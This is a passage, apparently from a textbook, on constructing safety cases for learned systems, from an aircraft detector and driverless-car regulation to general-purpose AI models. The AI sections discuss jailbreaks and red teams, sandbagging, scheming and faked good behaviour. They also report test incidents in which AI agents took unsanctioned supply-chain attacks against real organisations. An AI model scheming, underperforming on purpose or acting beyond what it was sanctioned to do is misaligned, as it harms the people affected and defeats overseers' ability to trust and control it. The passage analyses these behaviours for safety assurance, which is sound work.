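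Each reuse makes the recordings less useful, since developers learn which encounters caused trouble and correct those. Fresh recordings avoid this, but a version can still pass by chance. If a developer submits 20 versions that are all exactly at the limit, and the certifier tests each on a fresh set, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The certifier therefore needs to know how many versions failed before the one that passed.

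Under conservative Bayesian inference, the system's record from before retraining can still count as evidence, provided the certifier first states how confident they are that retraining did no harm. Because retraining can change the whole network, the applicant would have to justify high confidence by testing the new version.

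## Building a safety case for a system with a defined task

Zero misses in 3,270 encounters would show that the aircraft detector meets its limit of 9.2 misses in 10,000. But the certifier's criterion is expressed in collisions per flight hour. Meeting it also depends on how often encounters occur, whether the backup is reliable and whether pilots react in time, and no single test covers all of these. In a safety case, the applicant explains how the claims about each part combine and why the certifier should believe them.

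Safety cases spread in Britain after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that each operator, beyond following detailed rules, identify the major hazards of its own platform and show the regulator that it controlled them. Learned systems raise a similar problem, because nobody has yet written detailed rules that would make one safe.

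### The parts of a case

A safety case starts from a top claim, such as "the airplane's collision protection is safe enough for daylight flight outside cloud". Nobody can check that claim directly, so the applicant divides it into subclaims, and divides those again until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, which may be a test result, an analysis or a record. The argument is the reasoning for why the top claim follows if the subclaims are true, and why each piece of evidence supports its subclaim.

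The context in a safety case defines the terms used in its claims. For example, it might define "in time" as twelve seconds before a collision and specify whether "daylight" includes dusk. Defeaters are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning, and a good case records them along with the answers.

Applicants usually draw the structure as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, rectangles contain the claims, called goals. Parallelograms show how the author divided a goal, circles refer to evidence, and separate symbols mark context, assumptions and justifications. Claims-arguments-evidence (CAE), a notation from the London consultancy Adelard, has one main symbol for each of its three elements.

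GSN makes assumptions easy to find. CAE makes the reasoning harder to skip, because it normally puts an argument box between a claim and its support. In GSN, an applicant can draw an arrow from a test result straight to a goal without explaining why the result supports the goal. The choice of notation matters less than whether someone reads the argument critically, and an applicant can write the same case in plain text.

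### A short case for the aircraft detector

The top claim is that, in daylight and outside cloud, the airplane has no more than one collision per billion flight hours because its protection failed to respond in time. The argument is that such a collision needs a dangerous encounter, a miss by the detector and a failure of the radio backup, so the applicant can multiply the three rates. Five subclaims support it:

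- Dangerous encounters happen no more than once in 100,000 flight hours. The evidence is radar records of traffic in the airspace where the airplane will fly.
- The detector misses no more than 9.2 encounters in 10,000. The evidence is 3,270 test encounters without a miss, flight records showing that none of the test flights supplied training images, and a comparison of the test conditions with the operating domain.
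- When the detector misses an aircraft, the backup also fails in no more than 10.9% of cases. The evidence is tests of the receiver, a survey of how many aircraft carry working transponders, and an analysis of causes that could defeat both safeguards.
- The crew relies on the detector only in the approved conditions. The evidence is trials of a monitor that warns when the camera images are unlike those the developers planned for.
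- A warning twelve seconds before a collision leaves the pilot enough time to turn away. The evidence is simulator trials with distracted crews.

A safety case suits learned systems because each kind of evidence has a gap that another can partly fill. Test statistics put an upper bound on the miss rate, but only for conditions like those in the test. Data records show whether the test was fair and what it covered. The backup handles some of the remaining misses, and the monitor warns the crew when conditions drift from those tested. A certifier who received separate reports on these four subjects might not notice that two relied on the same assumption.

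### Three defeaters

Suppose a reviewer discovers that every test encounter took place between 10 a.m. and 3 p.m. If 3% of dangerous encounters happen with the sun low behind the other aircraft, and the detector misses one in twenty of those, they alone add 15 misses per 10,000 dangerous encounters, well over the limit. The clean test record could not have revealed this. This defeater undermines the evidence. The applicant can stage more encounters near dawn and dusk, or accept a certificate that excludes those hours.

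Another reviewer challenges the reasoning. The applicant tested the network as trained, but the airplane carries the converted version, so the results are genuine but describe a different network. The applicant can easily settle this by running the recorded encounters through the installed version. If that version misses one, the applicant no longer has a record without misses.

The most serious defeater contradicts the case directly. A reviewer finds in a trial flight report that a glider without a transponder passed close by and neither safeguard responded. One event is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that a single cause can defeat both safeguards. The FAA's rule on single failures forbids that however rare it is, so more testing of the same design would not help. The applicant has to change the design or narrow the operating domain.

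If the top claim depends on resolving a defeater that is still open, a certifier should not let answers to other defeaters, however many, make up for it.

### An argument adds no evidence

Drawing the diagram does not strengthen any test result, so the 3,270 encounters still support a miss rate below 9.2 in 10,000. The case reaches one in a billion, which no test could demonstrate, only by multiplying three rates. The result now depends heavily on the claim about the backup, whose 10.9% is the least certain number in the case because it includes the allowance for undiscovered shared causes.

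The certifier must not average strong subclaims with a weak one, because the argument needs all of them to be true. Suppose the certifier is 99% sure of four of the five subclaims and 50% sure of the one about the backup. The average is 89%, but the probability that all five are true is at most 50%. A case made entirely of 95% bounds can also give much less than 95% confidence in its conclusion. If the certifier is 95% sure of each subclaim and the doubts are unrelated, the probability that all five are true is about 77%.

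Averaging is less harmful where several pieces of evidence separately support the same claim. If flight tests alone are enough to establish the miss rate, adding a poor simulation study does not weaken the claim. The certifier has to work out whether the evidence is of this kind, and software that calculates an overall confidence score can get this wrong. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed methods for calculating such scores in 2017 and showed that they could give implausible results, even though their inventors had usually illustrated them with an example that gave a sensible one.

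### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

An applicant writes a safety case to get a certificate, so it has a reason to look for supporting evidence and stop when it has enough. Nancy Leveson, who, with Knight, ran the experiment on 27 independently written programs, made this her main criticism of safety cases in 2011. People whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and explain away the rest, which is called confirmation bias. She would rather have engineers try to show how the system could cause harm. She also pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases had made any industry safer.

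Her best example is the Nimrod, an RAF aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005 to find hazards of this kind. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the case was full of errors and had missed the danger. The people working on it had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for over thirty years. BAE Systems had presented the work as finished with more than 40% of the hazards still open. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had not read the reports it was supposed to check.

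The Nimrod case might have been unusually bad, but in 2006 William Greenwell, Knight and colleagues reported faulty reasoning in three other published safety cases, on air traffic and nuclear waste. They found missing evidence that was important, conclusions that the evidence did not support, and words used in two senses. These are ordinary mistakes, and a busy reader can miss them in a tidy document.

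Defenders of safety cases have three replies, and each helps with part of the problem. One is independent challenge, in which someone with no stake in the certificate looks for flaws in the case. The Nimrod nominally had an independent adviser, so a certifier should ask what the reviewers read, which claims they tried to break and what changed as a result, and should be concerned if the review of a long case changed nothing.

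Explicit defeaters come close to what Leveson asked for because they require the applicant to write down how its claims could be false. But an applicant can fill the list with doubts it already knows how to answer. Reviewers should therefore add their own doubts, and the certifier should look first at those the applicant left out.

The third reply is to combine the safety case with minimum rules. A ban on catastrophic single failures applies however persuasive the applicant's argument is. Rules can also miss hazards. Boeing worked under detailed rules when it rated an MCAS failure as "major", and they did not catch its mistaken assumption about pilots. But using both is stronger than using either alone, because a bad argument cannot override a rule, and a hazard that no rule mentions may still come up in the argument. Leveson is right that a safety case is poor protection when the applicant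 writes it alone and the certifier merely files it.

### AMLAS, for the learned component

An applicant who has never written a safety case for a neural network can start from a template. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, supply a process for developing the component and, beside it, ready-made argument patterns in which the applicant fills in the details. The process has six stages. For the aircraft detector they would look like this:

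1. **Scope.** Engineers take the safety requirement that the wider system places on the detector, and record where it will operate and what else protects the airplane.
2. **Safety requirements.** They turn this into things they can measure: a limit of 9.2 misses in 10,000 encounters, and robustness to haze, low sun and a dirty lens.
3. **Data.** They specify what the images must contain, collect them, and check that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
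4. **Learning.** Developers train the model, test it internally, and record why they chose this design over others.
5. **Verification.** People outside the development team test it on data that the developers have not seen.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model, test it inside the whole system, and plan for what happens when it is wrong.

Much of this overlaps with the development records that EASA wants. AMLAS adds an argument at each stage for why the records are good enough, which gives a reviewer a specific claim to challenge. At the data stage, for example, the applicant has to justify its claim that the images are complete, and a reviewer should ask whether they cover dawn and dusk.

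*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the whole method to a learned pedestrian detector for an emergency brake. The process calls for 34 pieces of documentation, which shows how much work even a small component takes. The paper is also useful as a complete public example of a safety case. The brake ran only in a simulator and in a deliberately narrow operating domain, so the case does not show that such a brake would be safe on a road.

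AMLAS covers only supervised learning done before deployment, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), and it always expresses safety requirements as model performance and robustness. It therefore suits a frozen detector, but not a system that keeps learning in service or a hazard that engineers cannot express as a score. A model can also meet every requirement from the second stage even if those requirements omit gliders. With ready-made patterns, people may also be tempted to fill in the blanks and think no further, which is roughly how the Nimrod case went wrong.

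### UL 4600, for the whole product

Car makers' first safety cases covered faults, such as a broken sensor or a short circuit. A driverless car can also hit someone even when every part works, because it misinterprets what its sensors detect. The industry group MISRA limited its 2019 guidelines to the safety case required by ISO 26262, the functional safety standard. It has since been trying to establish what an argument for highly and fully automated vehicles would need (*Safety assurance argument context for automated driving*, 2024).

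UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, was written for that wider problem. Its first edition appeared in 2020, and its principal author was Philip Koopman, whose objections to judging cars by net risk came up earlier. The manufacturer must build a safety case for the whole product over its whole life, including maintenance, updates and the people who interact with it, and have the case independently assessed. The standard sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular test.

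Most of the standard consists of long lists of things the case must consider. Some are mandatory, while the manufacturer may set others aside but usually has to record why. The lists draw on mistakes other engineers have already made, so they help counter the kind of confirmation bias that comes from not thinking of a hazard at all. They help less with hazards that are new to everyone.

UL 4600 also calls for measurements that would show a claim to be false once the product is in use. In the detector's case, the claim is that dangerous encounters happen no more than once in 100,000 hours. If the airplanes record three in their first 50,000 hours, either the claim is wrong or an event with a probability of about 1.4% has occurred. The applicant should decide in advance that such a result reopens the case. Because the standard leaves the acceptance criterion to others, a manufacturer could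 comply with it while using a criterion that is far too weak.

### The UN's rules for driverless vehicles

UN Regulation No. 185, which governments can still block until January 2027, makes the safety case central to approval. The manufacturer must describe the system, explain its safety concept, and set out claims, arguments and evidence that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. The case must cover reasonably foreseeable situations, and someone independent must review it. The global rules, GTR 26, have matching clauses, and the drafters often propose changes to both at once. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, comments on the global draft clause by clause.

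The rules also require a safety management system that covers development through use on the road, with internal and external audits, as Sidley describes. The manufacturer must specify the operating domain by geography, type of road, speed limit, weather, lighting and other traffic, and support its claims with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads.

The Alliance complains that the draft doesn't specify how many situations are enough and so creates "an infinite test space". According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the drafting papers, the European Commission has proposed guidance under which a manufacturer would judge coverage by the operating environment, the behaviours the vehicle needs, the types of scenario and the rules of the road. A footnote acknowledges that none of these can document coverage alone. For tests of how a vehicle falls back to a safe state, the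 Commission has dropped references to statistical methods from its revised text and asks the manufacturer to explain its choice of scenarios and their number. That may be realistic, but it leaves the assessor with less to check. An assessor can still ask what failure rate the chosen number of tests would rule out.

Organisations disagree about whether the independent reviewer may be an employee. The Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers with enough organisational separation, since outside reviewers are scarce and would see trade secrets. It also argues that no country can yet assess safety cases as deeply as the draft envisages. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, warns that without meaningful independent evaluation a safety case could become a "documentation exercise". It also wants minimum vehicle standards to apply regardless of the safety case. For failures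 that could kill many people, an outside reviewer is worth these drawbacks, because an employee who blocks a launch acts against their own company. But the Nimrod's adviser came from another company, so the certifier also has to check that the reviewer did the work.

The Alliance also points out that a frank list of defeaters could look like an admission in American lawsuits, where plaintiffs can demand a company's internal documents. A company that expects this will record fewer doubts. The Alliance wants legal protection for internal safety analyses, but complete protection would deprive injured people of evidence. A narrower rule might protect doubts that the company promptly reported to the certifier, but let plaintiffs obtain records of any it concealed.

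### Confirmatory tests

Under the global draft, each country may choose whether to run its own tests to confirm the manufacturer's results. The Alliance dislikes this uncertainty and suggests auditing the manufacturer's testing instead. Such an audit can find poor procedures but, unlike a test, does not directly check whether the car behaves as the safety case describes.

Under draft guidance, the assessor chooses test scenarios based on the feature, its operating domain and the scenarios in the safety case, and may also pick particular claims to check. The tests can take place inside the operating domain, at its edge or outside it, where the vehicle should detect that it must not continue. The assessor may run them in simulation if the simulator is suitable.

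A handful of tests cannot establish a failure rate, since 20 passes are compatible with failure in as many as 14% of similar scenarios. A small set of tests is more useful as a spot check on the manufacturer's evidence. If one in ten of the manufacturer's reported results were wrong, an assessor who repeated 20 scenarios chosen at random would have an 88% chance of including at least one with a wrong result. The manufacturer must not be able to predict which scenarios will be chosen, because it could prepare for them.

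Under a proposal that UNECE posted in July 2026, the assessor gives the results to the manufacturer if the vehicle appears to fail, and the manufacturer runs the same tests. If the manufacturer gets the same result, it develops a remedy and supplies evidence that the remedy works. If the results differ, the two discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do next.

The second outcome is risky where failures are intermittent. A fault that appears in one run in ten will be missed by a single repeat 90% of the time, and by ten repeats 35% of the time. The manufacturer should therefore have to explain the original failure even if the repeat succeeds. A separate proposal from SAE International would similarly require the manufacturer to find the root cause of a collision during testing and, if the driving system contributed, to show before approval that it had addressed the problem.

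Root causes may be hard to find in the newest designs. In October 2026, according to another GlobalAutoRegs summary, Japan asked the drafting group to consider "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does the whole job from perception to decision. Japan's concerns include that the model's decisions are opaque and hard to reproduce. The usual safety case also divides its top claim among detecting, predicting and steering, which doesn't fit a system where one model does the whole job. The manufacturer would have to rely more on tests of the whole vehicle, which reach the limits of testing sooner.

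Britain has also identified requirements in No. 185 that no assessment provision covers, and assessment provisions that correspond to no requirement. The guidance will not fix these mismatches, because it adds no requirements. UNECE describes a proposed introduction that would make the guidance's examples optional and have assessors judge each safety case on its own merits. The UN vehicle forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027.

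### Simulators and laboratories

Much of the evidence in a driverless car's safety case comes from simulation, so the assessor must judge whether the simulator is credible. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's approval rule for automated vehicles, lists five properties to assess: what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what skill its users need, and whether it suits the operating domain. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has published technical guidance on this assessment.

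The main way to check a simulator is to run the same events in simulation and in reality. If the aircraft detector gives its warning 14 seconds before a collision in the simulator but 11 seconds before in matching flights, the simulator overstates the warning time by 3 seconds. If the requirement is 12 seconds, a simulated warning at 14 seconds is therefore a failure. The comparison applies only to the conditions tested, so a good match in clear air is not evidence that the simulator is accurate in haze.

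The UN draft even covers the qualifications of the people who run the simulation. The Alliance objects that assessors should look at the credibility of the output, not individual employees' credentials. The output is the stronger evidence, but nobody can compare every simulated event with a real one, and a user who sets the sensor noise too low can produce thousands of convincing wrong results. Even if a diploma proves little, it is reasonable to ask who chose the settings and who checked them.

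Physical tests depend on the laboratory in a similar way. An international standard, ISO/IEC 17025, sets requirements for a laboratory's competence, impartiality and consistency. UNECE describes a proposed explanation that would let assessors use the standard to judge a laboratory without requiring the manufacturer or an outside test organisation to be accredited. A good test track without accreditation could then still be used, but the assessor would have to check for itself that the instruments were calibrated and that another team could reproduce the results. Accreditation would not be enough on its own, because a laboratory can measure braking distances accurately and still leave out the dangerous scenarios.

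## Building a safety case for a general-purpose AI model

The developer of a general-purpose model has to argue that it is safe enough for uses that nobody has thought of yet. The same model may summarise a contract for one user and look for security holes in a company's servers for the next. The aircraft detector has only one job, so its makers can describe where it will operate, list the ways it could contribute to a collision and count the aircraft it misses.

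### What changes without a fixed task

The list of hazards in a safety case for a general-purpose AI model is never finished. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that developers train a language model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and discover only afterwards what it can do. Testing therefore adds new hazards to the safety case as well as evidence about the known ones.

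The operating domain is also open-ended. A model can become more dangerous when someone connects it to new tools, changes its instructions or fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller set of examples). A company that builds a product on another firm's model may not learn that the model has changed. To claim anything definite, the applicant has to specify the model version, the tools it can use and who has access to it.

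Misuse has no counterpart in the detector's case, because haze occurs independently of the detector's weak spots, while people who want help with an attack search for a model's. Pai's failure probability for a network is the sum of how often each troublesome input occurs, which works for weather. But if someone finds a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards and posts it online, an input that had never occurred before may arrive thousands of times a day.

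Experience does not provide a failure rate for general-purpose AI models. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) therefore makes the top-level claim that the risk is not unacceptable, and gives no number because a number would suggest a precision that nobody can yet achieve. This is honest, but it leaves the certifier without a limit to compare the evidence with. The capability tiers in the EU's Code of Practice partly provide one.

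### Three ways to argue

A developer can argue that the model cannot cause catastrophic harm, that safeguards prevent it from doing so, or that the model would not do so even if it could. An inability argument has to hold with every safeguard switched off. In a safeguard argument, the developer accepts that the model is capable of the harm and relies on measures such as filters, monitoring and restricted access. A disposition argument relies on the model's tendency to behave well even when it has the chance to do harm. If the model itself might work against its safeguards, the developer has to show that they would contain it anyway, which is harder than showing that they stop human misuse.

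The way a developer releases a model limits which arguments its safety case can use. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone who downloads them can remove the filters and retrain the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The safety case then has to rest almost entirely on the model being unable to cause catastrophic harm, even after retraining. In October 2026 AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported on filtering the training data of open-weight biological models. The filtering worked, but fine-tuning might undo its effect.

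### An inability argument from 2024

Two years ago developers mostly relied on inability, whether or not they said so. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketched a case of this kind. It divides the claim that a model cannot cause serious harm into a set of capability "red lines" and offers evidence that the model crosses none of them. They did not claim that such a case would be sound, even for the models of the near future. Goemans and colleagues worked out one branch in detail, on cyberattacks. Their template descends from a claim about society to a test score:

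1. The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it. Someone else decides what is acceptable, taking the model's benefits into account.
2. The developer separates familiar kinds of attack from new ones. Testers can check the familiar kinds in advance. For new kinds, the developer relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline.
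3. For familiar attacks, the developer describes who might attack, how and against what, starting with the easiest combinations. The worked example is a technically minded non-expert who looks for flaws in critical infrastructure. The claim is that the model cannot raise this person to the next level of skill, that of a "cybersecurity apprentice".
4. Nobody can run the test on a real power grid, so testers use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the contestant has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. The pass mark comes from how well non-experts and apprentices do without the model.
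5. The developer chooses how to run the exercises: the model alone, the model with some human help, or people working with the model.
6. At the bottom is a result, for example that the model did not score above the apprentice's level, together with evidence that the testers tried hard enough to bring out its abilities.

The safety case depends heavily on testing the easiest attacks first. A model that cannot help a beginner with a simple attack is unlikely to help an expert with a hard one, so a developer can dismiss many dangers by testing a few. The test tasks must also be good substitutes for real attacks, and Goemans and colleagues list several defeaters, or reasons to doubt that they are. Testers under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the model does badly, and governments keep some methods of attack secret. A hostile state may also have better data for fine-tuning the model than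 the testers had.

A low score also doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, because the testers may have used poor prompts or too few tools. Under the template, testers therefore keep improving prompts, software and fine-tuning until more effort brings little gain. The model might also underperform deliberately, though Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024.

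The branch on new kinds of attack is weaker. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that the template attaches evidence directly to the claim that the model poses no such risk, with no argument in between. This gap matters because a plan to watch for attacks is evidence that the developer might notice one, but does little to show that none will happen. Goemans and colleagues themselves concede that harm could happen faster than the developer can respond, and that a developer has strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

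### What the 2026 tests did to it

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI, which built the simulation. The Decoder reports that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network had no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, which puts the lower bound on its success rate on this network at about 78%. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it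 completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards off, which is the right condition for judging whether a model lacks a capability.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), no human or AI defenders responded to the intrusions, a Windows protection for stored passwords was off, and a router fault let the models reach protected services without first breaking in from outside. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against concluding that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

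Those caveats matter a great deal to a company estimating its own danger, but the inability argument still fails. The developer has to show that the model cannot help a beginner. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and needed no human help, so a beginner's lack of skill would hardly limit an attack that the model carries out alone.

A developer could raise the red line. In tests on real software and hardware, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones, so the developer might claim inability at the Elite level. But the developer could then no longer argue from the model's failure at the easiest attack, and would need another argument to cover every attack below the Elite level. Failure on one network does not establish inability either. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy but solved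 17% of Irregular's Hard challenges.

The testing budget can also decide the result. AISI tracks the length of tasks, measured in human expert time, that models can complete with 80% reliability. It calculated the trend with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so the same limit would have stopped it about 3% of the way through. An inability claim should state the budget and explain why an attacker would not spend more, which is hard to do when a run costs $168.

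Evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability goes out of date quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that newer models have beaten that trend too. If the best models fall short of a dangerous task length by a factor of four, their successors would reach it in 16 months on the first estimate and in a little over nine on the second. Better software around a finished model and bigger budgets can also get more out of it, although the model does not improve by itself.

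Inability arguments remain useful for smaller models and for harms that the strongest models still cannot cause. Developers of the strongest models need a different argument for cyberattacks.

### Relying on safeguards

In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a safeguard argument requires three claims to be true: restrictions stop the model from using its dangerous abilities, nobody will modify it so that it can use them, and nobody will steal its weights. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the company's filters, however good those filters are.

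Evidence about the restrictions comes mainly from red teams, testers who try to get past them. A certifier needs to know how skilled the testers were, how long they tried and how close they came to succeeding, because professionals might succeed in a month where amateurs failed in two days. The developer can support the other two claims with controls on who may fine-tune the model and audits of its security.

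A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. One that works for a single request need not defeat the argument if the developer soon blocks it. Universal jailbreaks work for many different requests, and in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces them against the best-defended systems. If an attacker has one, the safety case depends on how quickly the developer notices. In another example, about a system that evaluates documents, Lee and colleagues accept monitoring that detects and logs incidents within 24 hours. That may be fast enough for documents, but GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over Zero Energy in about 15 hours, and its fastest run took just over five.

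OpenAI publicly moved from an inability argument to a safeguards argument while Astra was still unreleased. The company classifies a model as "Critical" if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI announced that preliminary tests could not rule out this level, and that it had expanded its testing of safeguards and security controls accordingly.

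OpenAI's announcement is short but contains recognisable parts of a safety case. In it, OpenAI defines a capability threshold, reports evidence on whether the model reaches it, acknowledges that it cannot claim the model lacks that level of capability, and relies on safeguards instead. To complete the case, OpenAI would need to explain how the safeguard tests justify releasing the model. That explanation would have to specify which attackers the safeguards must withstand, how often the red teams succeeded and how long a successful attacker could go unnoticed. OpenAI would also need to list the remaining doubts and commit to withdrawing the model if a specified result occurred. A certifier could tell from the announcement alone that the danger was real, but could not judge whether the response was adequate.

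### Relying on the model's disposition

Developers can support a disposition argument with tests that tempt the model to misbehave, records of its training, and research on the internal processes behind its behaviour. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. A training method reduced the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. This is a large improvement, but a 1% rate would still mean 10,000 failures if a model met a million similar temptations in use.

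The most direct defeater of a safety case is a record of the model doing what the developer says it would not do. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In such an attack, the intruder tampers with software that other people will install. During a routine cyber test at AISI, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and the institute later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack. One such episode shows that the failure is possible, and no number of runs in which the model behaves well will explain why it happened.

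Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of a model's disposition if the model can recognise that it is being tested. Fine-tuning can also change a disposition in unexpected ways. When researchers trained language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code, the models began to misbehave in many unrelated areas. An argument about the original model's disposition therefore does not cover the versions that customers fine-tune. For catastrophic harms, disposition is better treated as an extra layer of protection than as the whole safety case.

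### Layers that fail together

Developers usually combine several imperfect protections and hope that one will catch what another misses. How well this works depends on how often the protections fail together. Dung and Mai's *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the two extremes for ten protections that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in 10 billion times if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail on the same occasions.

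To see which extreme is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for training or designing models to behave safely with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the cheapest techniques are much alike. In one, people rate the model's answers. In another, a second model rates them, and in the third a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. According to Dung and Mai, the same five conditions could defeat all three:

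- AI abilities advance very far or in sudden jumps.
- The model learns early in training to fake good behaviour.
- Narrow fine-tuning has broad harmful effects, as with the insecure code.
- Judging an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing it.
- The model draws the wrong lesson from its safety training and behaves differently in new situations.

The overlap is unsurprising, because all three techniques adjust an already trained language model by rewarding or correcting its answers. They may therefore share weaknesses, so using all three probably adds less protection than combining techniques that work in different ways.

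Other pairs of techniques share fewer failure conditions. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which may expose a model that is faking. Representation engineering alters the internal activity that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai judge that only the last of the five conditions clearly defeats both techniques. They conclude that research money should often go to a technique with unusual weaknesses, even if a more familiar one fails less often.

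These are qualitative judgements, and they are not always consistent. For example, the summary table rules out deception and collusion as weaknesses of iterated amplification, a method in which people break tasks into parts for AI systems to solve, but the text describes both as possible. A certifier could use the analysis to decide which overlaps to investigate, but not to estimate a probability of failure.

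Dung and Mai leave out filters and monitoring. Overlapping failures are easier to measure there than in the aircraft detector, because a red team can produce failures on purpose. Suppose a red team collects 1,000 prompts that get past a model's training to refuse, and the output filter misses 300 of the harmful answers. The filter's failure rate on these answers is 30%, even if it catches 99% of harmful answers in a general test. The 30% is the figure to use in the safety case, and attackers who know about both layers may push it higher.

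### The dispute over method

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering and law at the University of York, think that AI developers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the practice behind it. In established industries, engineers begin the safety case at the start of design and maintain it until the system is retired. They identify hazards, remove those they can, reduce the rest and record why they accept the remaining risk. Most AI safety cases begin with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found no sufficiently serious problems. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that a test flight without a crash would never be enough to show that an aircraft is safe.

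A safety case that relies on final tests has all the weaknesses of those tests. But the comparison with aircraft shows why developers rely on testing. An engineer who strengthens a propeller can calculate how that changes the damage from a bird, while a developer who removes virology papers from the training data has to test the finished model to find out what has changed. Records of development decisions would still help, because a certifier could use them to see which hazards the developer considered and when, and whether it chose a riskier design to improve performance.

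The institutes defend a more modest aim for safety cases. Goemans and colleagues expected even imperfect cases to make developers' reasoning explicit and show where people disagree, though they never presented their template as a guarantee. The cyber template has met this expectation by spelling out the step from the easiest attacker to all the others, so anyone can see which step the Zero Energy results invalidated. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, however, thinks that safety cases have bad effects on people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

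Benjamin Hilton, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at AISI set out the institute's approach more fully in 2025 and listed open problems, including what the top claim should be. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that this paper discusses risk assessment and steps taken during development, but find the discussion thin. They also object to its suggestion that arguments from a company's safety culture apply only to less capable systems. The institute has reason not to rest a case on culture, since a good culture cannot show that a dangerous model is safe. But the claims that nobody will steal the weights and that someone will act on an alarm at night depend on how the company works, and these claims matter more as the model becomes more dangerous.

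Lee and colleagues, most of them at Australia's national science agency, reviewed 112 studies and found three common faults in safety cases. Many rest on the claim that a system is no worse than some baseline, without establishing how safe the baseline is or how much worse would be too much. Many cite tests but omit who ran them, how recent they are or what they covered. At most a tenth connect their claims to monitoring after release. The paper offers templates that require the author to fill in this missing information and list the changes that would require a new assessment.

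The paper's worked example shows how hard the first fault is to avoid. In a government pilot, an AI model replaced one of two people who score bids for contracts. Nobody knows the correct scores, so the pilot compared consistency. Across 200 invented bids, two human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and a human with the AI 2.8%. If those figures are shares of bids, the difference is less than half a bid. The paper allows 5%, so the AI could have been noticeably less consistent than the human it replaced and still have passed as "no worse". Agreement is also a poor guide to safety, since two reviewers can agree on a bad decision.

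For systems that change often, one of the templates requires the developer to show that an update is not significantly worse than the previous version or an alternative system. Significance here is statistical, so a small test will miss a small decline. If each update made a model 5% riskier and the tests missed it, a developer releasing two updates a month would more than triple the risk in a year. The developer should therefore also compare each version with a fixed baseline, ideally the version the certifier originally approved.

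## Detecting and handling fabricated or withheld evidence

Certifiers rarely watch the tests that a safety case relies on. The applicant runs them or pays a laboratory to run them, then submits a report. If the laboratory never flew the 3,270 encounters, or the applicant left out the ones that went badly, the upper bound calculated from them is worthless. The certifier therefore also has to judge evidence integrity, which is whether the evidence records what people did and found.

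### Four faults

A report on the aircraft detector could mislead a certifier in any of these ways:

- **Invented data.** Nobody flew the encounters, and someone typed in plausible warning times.
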